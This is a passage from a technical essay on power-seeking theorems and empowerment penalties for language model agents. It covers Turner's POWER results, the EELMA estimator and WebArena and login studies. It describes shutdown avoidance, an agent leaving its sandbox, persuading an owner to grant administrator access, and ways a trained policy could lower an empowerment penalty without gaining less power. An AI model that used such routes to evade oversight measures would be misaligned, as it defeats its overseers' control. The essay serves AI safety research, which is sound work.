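In the shop example, administrator access raised the agent's chance of success from 90% to 95%, but those numbers were made up. Proofs can settle part of the question of whether power helps an agent earn reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. A separate theorem, which Song and colleagues restate for language model agents, connects effective empowerment to average reward over many goals. Neither result shows that an empowerment penalty would work, but together they help show where the argument for one has gaps.

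### Why most reward functions favour more options

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state $s$, they draw a reward function $R$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, work out the total discounted reward $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ that the best policy for $R$ would collect from there, and average over many draws. They write the result in capitals:

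$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the value bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent must choose between a left branch that leads to one end state and a right branch that leads to a junction with three. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches. Only long-run reward counts ($\gamma = 1$), and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER is then 1/2 on the left, the average of one draw, and 3/4 at the junction, the average of the best of three. Going right is optimal whenever the highest of the four rewards is on the right, which has probability 3/4.

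The argument doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Whenever an assignment makes left optimal, swapping the left reward with the one at a fixed end state on the right makes right optimal. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so right is optimal in at least as many assignments as left. Here it is optimal in 18 of the 24.

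The general condition is that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, meaning that some swap of states turns every path on the smaller side into a path on the larger side. If this holds and the two branches stay separate, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among states favour the larger side as favour the smaller. Few environments have this exact symmetry, but when $\gamma = 1$, only the places where the agent can end up have to match, so many more environments meet the condition.

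Shutdown is the simplest application of the theorems. It's a single end state, so if the agent could settle in several others instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

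An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, though. In a counterexample from the same paper, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability only 1/3. For most reward functions, north is a detour. Logging in as administrator can be a detour too, since an agent that only has to correct a price gains nothing from the extra steps.

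### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely anyone is to use them. Suppose the 64 outcomes available to the administrator include the 4 available to the editor. If each of the 64 were equally likely to be the goal, the agent would need the administrator's login 60 times out of 64. But the owner presumably chose an editor account because most of the jobs are price corrections. If 95% of jobs need only that account, the login is an unnecessary step in those jobs. Turner and colleagues recognise that developers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

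Learned policies are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they are. The paper covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. One of the paper's examples takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and chooses B otherwise. This procedure isn't rational, but swapping 1 with any other number turns a choice of A into a choice of B, and it chooses B for five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

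This describes language model agents better than optimality does, since a developer can give the same agent a different job by changing the prompt or the training reward. It also suggests that successful training against power-seeking would produce an agent that takes on many different jobs but leaves unnecessary logins alone in all of them. The theorem doesn't address whether an empowerment penalty would produce such an agent.

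An agent's power also depends on what it knows how to do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two end states on the left, both easy to reach, and three on the right, two of which each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. The right side has more POWER, but an agent that will never find those actions has more real choice on the left. They define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this version is 1/2 at the start for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The agent gains this power by learning, without any new access. Potential empowerment stays the same because it is already calculated for the best way of acting, so a penalty on it wouldn't reflect the gain.

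In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training and assume that the agent has learned one of them. These goals can differ on situations that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramár prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent facing a new choice between shutting down and carrying on will probably carry on. This is a decent reply to the objection that nobody trains agents on random rewards, since some randomness remains in whatever training left open. However, the proof assumes that the agent has a goal, and that training didn't favour the compliant goals among those that fit. A language model arrives with habits learned from human text, which could make it more or less likely to carry on.

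In his later essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it and needn't become something the agent pursues. If he's right, the optimal policy for a reward function is weak evidence about the policy that training with that function will produce.

Philosophers have found mixed support for expecting even ideally rational agents to seek power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards acquiring resources, and thinks the biases he does find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), agrees that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it's often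 impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, an administrator account clearly gives more power than an editor account if it can do everything the editor account can and more. It's much less clear whether access to customers' email addresses gives more power than access to supplier contracts.

### What high empowerment implies about reward

Turner and colleagues start from reward and draw conclusions about power. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, start from effective empowerment and draw conclusions about reward. They proved their result for a person working alongside a robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment. Song and colleagues adapt it to a language model agent acting alone:

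$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi)} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{e}\,\bar{J}_\gamma(\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is effective empowerment, $\bar{J}_\gamma$ is the average reward over many possible goals, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\kappa$ is how strongly the agent favours better actions (both papers call it $\beta$). The proof uses natural logarithms, so empowerment is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

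Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum average reward of $(e/\kappa)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$. If $\kappa = e$, an agent with 0.16 nats of effective empowerment must have an average reward of at least 0.4, on a scale where the maximum is 1. If the agent is twice as decisive ($\kappa = 2e$), the same empowerment guarantees only 0.2.

The result needs four assumptions:

- **Goals are uniform.** No state is more likely to be rewarded than any other. In the shop, deleting every customer record would have to be as likely a goal as correcting a price.
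- **The agent is Boltzmann-rational.** It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\kappa$ times the reward it expects to follow.
- **The environment is ergodic.** The agent can eventually reach every state.
- **The horizon is long.** The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

The proof has two main steps,

$$I(A;S_+) \;\le\; I(A;R) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{\kappa}{e}\,\bar{J}\Big)^2,$$

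where $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions, $S_+$ is a state far in the future and $R$ is its goal. Over a long enough horizon, the direct effects of an action fade. The action then carries information about the future only because it reveals which goal the agent is pursuing, and that gives the first inequality. The second comes from a limit on how much an agent's choices can reveal. If $k$ actions have values between 0 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice among them has an entropy of at least $\log k - (\kappa/e)^2$. It can't be much more predictable than a random choice unless the agent is very decisive.

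The first step fails when actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent chooses at random between permanently deleting the customer records and publishing them. It has 1 bit of effective empowerment however far ahead one looks, because the effects of its choice are permanent. But its random choice means that $\kappa = 0$, so the right-hand side of the bound is 0 and the inequality is false. The strong form of ergodicity that the proof relies on excludes this case. That's a serious restriction for a theorem about power, since irreversible actions are some of the most worrying ones an agent can take.

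Song and colleagues' version also adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the average reward on the right-hand side, so a high value could partly reflect randomness instead of competence.

Under these assumptions, the bound gives some support for the idea that an empowerment bonus rewards general capability. Increasing effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 nats at $\kappa = e$ doubles the minimum average reward from 0.2 to 0.4. The average weights all goals equally, including those that nobody should want an agent to achieve. Actual reward needn't rise, because it may already be above the minimum. Training can also make the agent more decisive, which increases $\kappa$ and lowers the minimum again.

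The bound provides no such support for a penalty, because it sets no upper limit on reward. If effective empowerment is zero, the inequality requires only that average reward isn't negative, so the agent could be useless or excellent. For example, the fully predictable administrator agent described earlier has zero effective empowerment but may be very good at its job. Low effective empowerment therefore doesn't show that an agent is incapable, let alone safe.

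The inequality implies that an agent with very low average reward can't have high effective empowerment. Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had a fairly high empowerment estimate. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because those tasks reward a small selection of outcomes, whereas the theorem averages over rewards on every state. Song and colleagues use the theorem to motivate the hypothesis that empowerment tracks task performance, which they then test by measurement.

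### Fewer bits can mean more power

Ji and colleagues prove a newer bound that doesn't assume Boltzmann rationality. In their setting, an agent has a fixed set of skills, learns what the reward function is, and picks the best skill for it. They assume a finite number of states, with rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on 0. The agent's average reward is then at least

$$\frac{I(Z;S_+ \mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8,$$

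or roughly half the effective empowerment of its skills in nats. Skills with 2 bits of effective empowerment (1.39 nats) guarantee an average of about 0.69, where a skill chosen without knowing the reward would average 0.

Like the earlier bound, this one is a minimum, so an agent can't necessarily earn more from a state with more empowerment. Ji and colleagues show this by comparing a state where an agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes with one where it can reach any of three, but less reliably. Suppose the agent in the second state reaches its chosen outcome 85% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random. The first state has 1 bit of potential empowerment and the second has about 0.83 bits. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward of the best choice is 0.667 from the first state and 0.694 from the second.

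Those averages are also the POWER of the two states at $\gamma = 1$. A penalty on potential empowerment would therefore steer the agent towards the second state, where it has fewer bits of empowerment but more POWER. The difference is small, but it shows that penalising one measure of power can increase another.

Turner and colleagues found a different mismatch between the two measures. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms at the first step and one of two other rooms at the second. In one building, the first room determines the second, while in another, the agent can choose freely both times. Empowerment is 1 bit at either step in both buildings because the agent can reach two rooms each time. But if the best room at the first step doesn't lead to the best room at the second, only the agent that chooses freely both times can visit both. POWER reflects this difference because it adds up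 rewards along the whole path.

The disagreement can be much larger when some outcomes matter more than others. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while the agent's ability to adapt to an uneven distribution of rewards is close to zero. For example, an agent that can write any of a thousand internal notes has about 10 bits of potential empowerment. If nobody's goals depend on the notes, those bits are useless, but they would incur a larger empowerment penalty than the 6 bits of the administrator account. They also show that in continuous environments, empowerment can grow without limit as the agent distinguishes ever smaller differences between outcomes, even though the agent gains almost nothing from this.

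### From a penalty to less power-seeking

In the example with one end state on the left and three on the right, a penalty works as intended. The left branch has 0 bits of potential empowerment and the junction on the right has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58. If the developer penalises these bits once at weight $\lambda$, the agent goes right only when the best reward there exceeds the left one by more than $1.58\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of going right drops from 75% to about 59%, and the agent gives up the extra options only when they would have raised its reward by less than 0.16. Above about $\lambda = 0.63$, it never goes right.

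This is compatible with the theorem of Turner and colleagues, who count every way of reassigning the total reward, including those that move the penalty to the left branch. The developer keeps the penalty on the right, and so chooses from the minority of reward functions that favour fewer options.

Part of this generalises. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at weight $\lambda_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Write $R_i$ for the expected task reward of each policy and $\hat{E}_i$ for its expected total of estimated empowerment. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

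$$R_1 - \lambda_1\hat{E}_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1\hat{E}_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2\hat{E}_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2\hat{E}_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(\hat{E}_1 - \hat{E}_2) \ge 0$, so $\hat{E}_2 \le \hat{E}_1$. A heavier penalty never increases the estimated empowerment of the best policy. This holds for potential and effective empowerment, as long as the developer uses the same estimator at both penalty weights.

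That proves the first step in the argument that penalising empowerment reduces power-seeking, but only for the best policy, which training may not find. The next step, that a lower estimate means lower empowerment, assumes the estimator is accurate on the behaviour that training produces. If the penalty is on effective empowerment, a better estimator wouldn't be enough. In the earlier login example, an agent that always logs in avoids the penalty entirely, so that is the best policy however large $\lambda$ is.

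Lower potential empowerment implies less power in some environments but not in others. If every outcome is reliable and all goals are equally likely, potential empowerment and POWER both increase with the number of end states the agent can reach, so a penalty that reduces one reduces the other. If outcomes are unreliable, lower potential empowerment can come with higher POWER, as in the case with 1 bit and 0.83 bits. The same can happen if some goals are more likely than others.

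No theorem shows that reducing an agent's power also reduces its power-seeking. The proofs use rewards, states and probabilities, none of which represents what a task needs or what the owner has permitted. A penalty could reduce an agent's average power by making it abandon jobs that need the administrator login, while it still logs in as administrator for jobs where the extra access isn't needed but increases its reward.

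## Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Penalising estimated empowerment reduces an agent's actual empowerment only if the estimate stays accurate on the behaviour that training produces. EELMA appears to be the only published estimator for agents that read and write text, so for now we have to judge that accuracy from how Song and colleagues built and tested it. Their tests suggest that EELMA identifies fairly well which positions give an agent more control in small games, and does so to some extent on websites. The tests also showed that an agent can score high or low for several reasons that have little to do with its power.

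### From recorded runs to bits

EELMA needs only records of an agent's runs, not a simulator or a list of every page the agent could reach. Each training example consists of the current page, the action the agent took there, and a page from a random number of steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, the later page comes ten steps ahead on average. The method then has four steps:

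1. A pretrained embedding model converts each page and action into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A small trainable network shrinks each vector to 32 numbers.
2. One encoder, $\phi$, processes the current page twice, once alone and once combined with the action. A second encoder, $\psi$, processes the later page.
3. The dot product of the two encoders' outputs is a score for how well the later page fits. Training raises the score of the page that really followed and lowers the scores of later pages from other runs.
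4. After training, EELMA subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the difference over the recorded runs:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_t,a_t)^\top\psi(s_*) - \phi(s_t)^\top\psi(s_*)\big].$$

The training in step 3 uses InfoNCE, a method that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* had already used this kind of contrastive training to estimate the empowerment of a person working with a robot. Let $x$ be the current page, with or without the action, $y_1$ the page that really followed, and $y_2,\dots,y_K$ the pages from other runs. If $f$ is the score, training maximises

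$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_k)}}\right].$$

The fraction is $K$ times the probability that the scores give to the true page. EELMA uses batches of 256. Suppose the current page alone gives the true later page a probability of 1/8 among the 256 candidates, which is $\log_2(256/8) = 5$ bits, and adding the agent's click raises the probability to 1/4, which is 6 bits. The click then contributes 1 bit. This is the chain rule for mutual information,

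$$I(S,A;S_*) - I(S;S_*) = I(A;S_* \mid S),$$

and the right-hand side is effective empowerment.

### Offsets and ceilings

However, EELMA's last step subtracts raw scores, not the two logarithms, and InfoNCE doesn't fully determine these scores. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the best score as $\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ can be any function of $x$. If the encoders add 2 to every score involving a particular login click, the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow by the same factor, so the training objective doesn't change. But the estimate for that click rises by 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

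Song and colleagues write these offsets as constants and acknowledge that they may not fully cancel. Since the same encoder produces both scores, much of the offset probably does cancel. A remainder that is the same for every action does little harm, at least when runs have the same length. But if the remainder depends on the action, a policy penalised for empowerment could learn to phrase a command in whatever way lowers the estimate, without changing what the command does.

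Subtracting the logarithms would remove the offset but limit the estimate to at most $\log K$, because the true page is one of the $K$ candidates and the fraction therefore can't exceed $K$. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound on the mutual information and note that it becomes loose when the true value exceeds $\log K$.

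With 256 candidates, each of the two terms has a ceiling of 8 bits. This ceiling could still affect EELMA's averages on WebArena, which are all below 1 bit, because most of the information in the two terms may come from the page. If the agent is editing a particular product, the current page may be enough to pick out the true later page from 255 pages that belong to other runs. Both terms are then 8 bits, and the agent's action appears to contribute nothing even if the action determines whether the product gets deleted. Poole and colleagues point out that the best scores don't depend on the number of candidates. A developer could therefore train with 256 and evaluate against 65,536 stored pages, which would raise the ceiling to 16 bits.

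Neither way of subtracting guarantees a lower bound on empowerment, because if the page-only term is too low, the difference is too high. The proof that InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information also assumes that the wrong candidates are drawn independently. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without this assumption, the InfoNCE estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. EELMA takes its wrong candidates only from other runs, which probably violates the assumption slightly.

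For a penalty, an upper bound would be more useful than a lower bound because it would never underestimate the agent's empowerment. Poole and colleagues describe upper bounds, but computing them for empowerment would require the exact probability of each later state given the action, which is available for a small game but not for a website.

### Checks against known values

Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in small games, where they could count how often each action in each state led to each later state. They used 800 runs, with GPT-4o-mini moving around Gridworld, a five-by-five grid with boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Across states, EELMA's estimates correlated strongly with the values calculated from these counts. The estimates were lowest when boxes trapped the agent in two squares and highest when it could push the boxes around.

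EELMA was less accurate about the amount of empowerment. Its average estimate was 0.149 bits in Gridworld, against a counted value of 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, against 0.295. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by trial and error could tolerate errors of this size, since the tuned $\lambda$ would compensate for them. The errors would matter more to a developer who sets a budget in bits.

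More seriously, Song and colleagues tested the estimator on the same agent it had learned from, so the games provide no evidence about how well the estimator scores behaviour that appears only later in training.

Song and colleagues also had a small language model reword the state descriptions, so that the same position appeared in many phrasings. Counting fails badly here because it treats each phrasing as a new state. Their results for EELMA on the reworded Tower of Hanoi seem contradictory. In the main results, its root-mean-square error is 0.127 bits, slightly better than the 0.158 bits with the original format. In an appendix, they report an average estimate of 0.025 bits, when the true average is 0.295, and write that performance "degrades substantially". Those averages differ by 0.27 bits, and the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than that difference if both sets of results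 cover the same states with the same weights.

The appendix seems safer to rely on until someone resolves this. It also suggests a cause: the rewording didn't always preserve the position. One version of a full stack of disks called the disks "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". EELMA still performed well in Gridworld, where the rewordings kept the coordinates, with an average of 0.155 bits. Real websites presumably fall between these two cases.

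Retraining the estimator during reinforcement learning is also risky, because the estimator's training can collapse. On the reworded Gridworld, Song and colleagues cut the error from 0.107 to 0.056 bits by adapting the embedding model with a small set of added weights. But training collapsed when they fine-tuned the model's last two layers or the whole model, though they think other settings might prevent this. If it happened partway through training an agent, the empowerment term would become noise, and the agent would keep learning from it.

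In the games, the score also depends on the agent's skill, even when the available moves stay the same. When the agent was not instructed to reason before acting, its estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting it remember three previous steps instead of none raised the estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues also computed potential empowerment for these games, and the agents' effective empowerment fell further below it as they added boxes or disks. If training penalised EELMA's estimate, an agent could therefore reduce the penalty by reasoning less, although it would also lose task reward.

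### Websites and customer service

On WebArena, Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, and copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. They compared EELMA's empowerment estimates with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration panel, but the relationship was flat on the shop. They suggest that shop tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer, depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

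Each of these correlations covers only four models. A rank correlation over four untied points can be 0.8 or 1 but nothing in between, so the figures presumably count repeated trainings of the estimator as separate points. The underlying numbers are less tidy than the correlations suggest. For the three models with full published figures, the average estimates and the share of tasks completed were:

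| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shop | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment on every site but completed the most tasks only on GitLab. On Reddit, o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower estimated empowerment. o3 had a lower discounted reward than GPT-4o because it took longer, but a higher one than GPT-4o-mini, so discounting doesn't explain why its estimate was below GPT-4o-mini's. If a developer added the average estimate to the reward once per run, a bonus above about 0.09 per bit would favour GPT-4o's behaviour on Reddit over o3's, even though GPT-4o's success rate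 there was three percentage points lower.

For all three models, the estimates are also higher for the shop than for its administration panel. Anyone worried about power would want the opposite, since an administrator can change prices and delete accounts while a shopper mostly looks at products. Part of the difference may come from the estimator, but a shopper's clicks do lead to many different pages, and effective empowerment counts each distinguishable page regardless of the consequences of reaching it. With the same $\lambda$ for both sites, a penalty would be heavier for browsing the shop than for administering it.

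Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the pooled correlation is 0.71 over six combinations (three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline and retail tasks). To be significant at the 5% level, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 with 16 combinations and 0.89 with six, so neither result is strong evidence. EELMA still did better than simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is. The best of five such measures reached 0.16 on WebArena, and the entropy of the states an agent visited gave −0.71 on τ-bench, because the weaker models behaved more erratically.

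On the airline tasks, which the models passed 28–34% of the time, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did discounted reward. On the retail tasks, which they passed only 3–7% of the time, estimated empowerment fell with model size, because the smaller models' varied invalid tool calls raised their estimates.

### The login study

Of these tests, the login study comes closest to power-seeking. The agent had to find and enter the administrator's credentials. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, and those runs averaged about 12 steps. Without memory it failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

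The earlier averages of 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones give each run equal weight, which stops a run with many attempts from dominating. The averages over individual entries show more detail:

| Entry | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |

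The difference is clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to finite samples or approximation error. Random noise should mostly average out over 265 entries, so the estimator probably has a systematic error on wrong passwords, perhaps from the offsets described above.

Valid usernames score more than twice as high as valid passwords, which is odd because a username alone doesn't give access to anything. A likely explanation is that an agent that types the right username has already read the credentials page and will probably log in soon. If the estimator's input includes the current page but not the agent's memory, typing the username predicts later access without causing it. This could help with monitoring, since the score rises before the agent logs in. But if the score were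 used as a penalty in training, some of the penalty would apply to actions that give the agent no power.

Every task in this study required the login, so the results can't show whether EELMA scores necessary and unnecessary logins differently, and nothing in the measure should make it do so. Song and colleagues nevertheless say, in their summary for general readers, that EELMA highlights moments when an agent gains "unexpected access or influence". The study also compares averages, whereas a training reward would depend on the score of each login, which could often be wrong even when the averages differ this clearly.

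### What a policy would learn from the errors

Errors that are tolerable in an evaluation can get worse in training, because training moves the policy towards whatever the estimator overrates. Qwen2.5-32B's score may contain such an error. The model left WebArena's copy of Reddit in 43 runs, more than twice as often as any other model. Of its visits outside, 130 were to the real Reddit, 49 to blank pages and 41 to Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues think this variety inflated its score.

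A bonus would reinforce leaving the sandbox that keeps an agent in training away from real accounts. A penalty would discourage leaving, as a developer would want, but only by penalising the variety of pages the agent visits. An agent that always went to the same outside page would avoid most of the penalty, as a predictable administrator would, because its behaviour would have low entropy.

The invalid tool calls on τ-bench would cause the most trouble early in training. When an agent almost never succeeds, the task reward is the same for nearly every run, and GRPO then amplifies any differences in the empowerment term. With a bonus, the agent would learn to make up more kinds of invalid call before it learned to make valid ones. With a penalty, it could raise its reward by repeating one invalid call and getting the same error message each time, without improving at the task.

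Instead of using the estimator, a developer might ask a language model to rate each state's empowerment. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a definition of empowerment and statistics about each state. Its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high. However, the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 and gave the formula for potential empowerment, while the correct answers were effective empowerment in bits, mostly well below 1, so even sensible ratings would have been too high.

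If every rating were too high by the same factor, the developer could reduce $\lambda$ by that factor. An error that varied between states would be harder to correct, because a penalised policy would drift towards the states that the model overrates least. None of this shows whether a language model can judge if an action seeks more power than the task needs, because that is a different task from estimating empowerment in bits.

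Song and colleagues also say that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do. In the shop, the agent could email the owner a persuasive case for giving it administrator rights. If the owner agrees the next day, after the run has ended, the recorded pages don't show what the email achieved. A penalty that applies to logging in but barely to persuasion would favour persuasion as a way to gain access. This may matter more as agents become more capable, since they will have more ways to get what they want through people.

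### Estimating potential empowerment from old runs

The October 2026 paper *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* estimates potential empowerment, which an agent can't lower by becoming predictable. Its method uses only recorded transitions (state, action and next state), which can come from any policy.

The method learns 50 skills along with a model of where each skill would lead. Let $M_z(x; s, a)$ be the probability that the state at a random later time is $x$, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. These probabilities have to satisfy

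$$M_z(x; s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,[x = s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, M_z(x; s').$$

Here $[x = s]$ is 1 if $x$ is the current state and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $M_z(x; s')$ averages over the actions that skill $z$ might take there. The future from the current state is mostly the future from the next state. The method can therefore work out where a skill would lead by joining pieces of different runs, even if no run followed that skill from start to finish. It also adjusts the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, while a further term keeps them close to the recorded actions. The empowerment estimate for a state is the mutual information between the skill and the future state, as in the skill-based definition of Ji and colleagues.

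For the shop agent, this would fix EELMA's most obvious weakness as a penalty. Suppose the current agent always makes the same edit as administrator, but older runs show administrators changing prices and exporting customer data. The method could count those possibilities without anyone trying them in a copy of the sandbox. Its estimate is also limited by the number of skills. With 50 skills it can be at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, slightly less than the 6 bits of the administrator account in the earlier example, so a developer would need more skills for an account with broad access.

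The evidence for this estimator is much thinner than the evidence for EELMA, and none of it involves language models. The paper applies it to simulated mazes, an ant-like robot with a ball, and a robot arm with a cube. The true values are intractable to compute in these environments, so the paper checks whether the estimates look reasonable, and they do. Estimated empowerment peaks at junctions in the maze and collapses at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. It rises as the ant approaches the ball and falls when the ant kicks the ball away.

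A version of EELMA adapted to continuous actions gave a noisy map of the same environments that captured only the coarser trends. This comparison has limited relevance for websites because the adaptation uses a different contrastive loss and the actions are joint movements instead of text.

The paper also warns that adding the estimate directly to the reward could stop an agent from leaving high-empowerment states. Its own bonus uses the highest estimate reached in a run, so that leaving such a state does not reduce the bonus. If the same design were used as a penalty, the penalty would depend on the most power the agent held at any point, so an agent that had logged in as administrator could not reduce it by logging out.

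The method can badly underestimate power when the recordings show too little variety. In one dataset, the ant nearly always dribbled the ball when the ball was close. When the term that keeps skills close to the recordings was too strong, every skill involved dribbling too, and the estimate dropped exactly where the ant had the most control. Similarly, if the only available records showed an administrator always making the same edit, the estimator might score the administrator account as nearly powerless, and an empowerment penalty would then do little to discourage the agent from using it.

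## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward or penalise an agent's own power

The errors in EELMA's estimates matter because training on those estimates would move an agent towards the errors, but Song and colleagues did no such training. Other researchers have trained agents in games and simulated robots, some rewarding empowerment and others penalising some form of power. Their results show how a policy changes when power is part of the reward, but none of the agents was a language model working through tools, so the results apply to the shop agent only by analogy.

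### Bonuses in small worlds and simulated robots

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, estimated potential empowerment from images of small grid worlds. The standard exact method goes through every possible state, which becomes infeasible once a room contains a few movable objects. They instead trained a network to predict which sequence of five actions led from one image to another. In a two-room layout where the exact values could also be computed, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with them.

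In these experiments, the agent had no task reward. At each step, it calculated the expected empowerment after each available action and took the action with the highest value. It survived in a maze that was filling with lava by walling off a corridor, and it kept away from a predator in a simulated arena. But *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that these experiments relied on planning, which requires a model of what each action leads to. They don't show what a policy learns from an empowerment reward.

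Another of their worlds has two rooms, a locked door and a key. Empowerment is highest around the key until the agent picks it up, and then highest near the door. The administrator's password in the shop would have a similar effect. If the horizon is long enough to include logging in, the agent's potential empowerment is already high when the credentials page is one click away. Most of the penalty would then fall on getting near the password, and little on the login itself. The earlier figures of 2 and 6 bits are for a horizon too short to include logging in.

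In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) put empowerment and task reward into one objective. Their first version adds a bonus on effective empowerment, which has the same form as the per-step reward that Belikov uses. They also tried a second version, which trains a separate policy on empowerment alone and rewards the main agent according to how much empowerment that policy has in each state. The main agent can't increase this bonus by acting more randomly, because the bonus depends only on the agent's state.

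They tested both versions on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten training runs for each. The bonuses improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. The first version also helped a four-legged robot early in training, and the second helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. However, neither version consistently beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong standard algorithm without the bonus. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that task reward and empowerment can conflict, because a task's highest rewards may be in states with low empowerment. In their grid world, the goal is in the lower left, but an agent trained on empowerment alone gives the highest values to the upper right, where it can reach the most other states.

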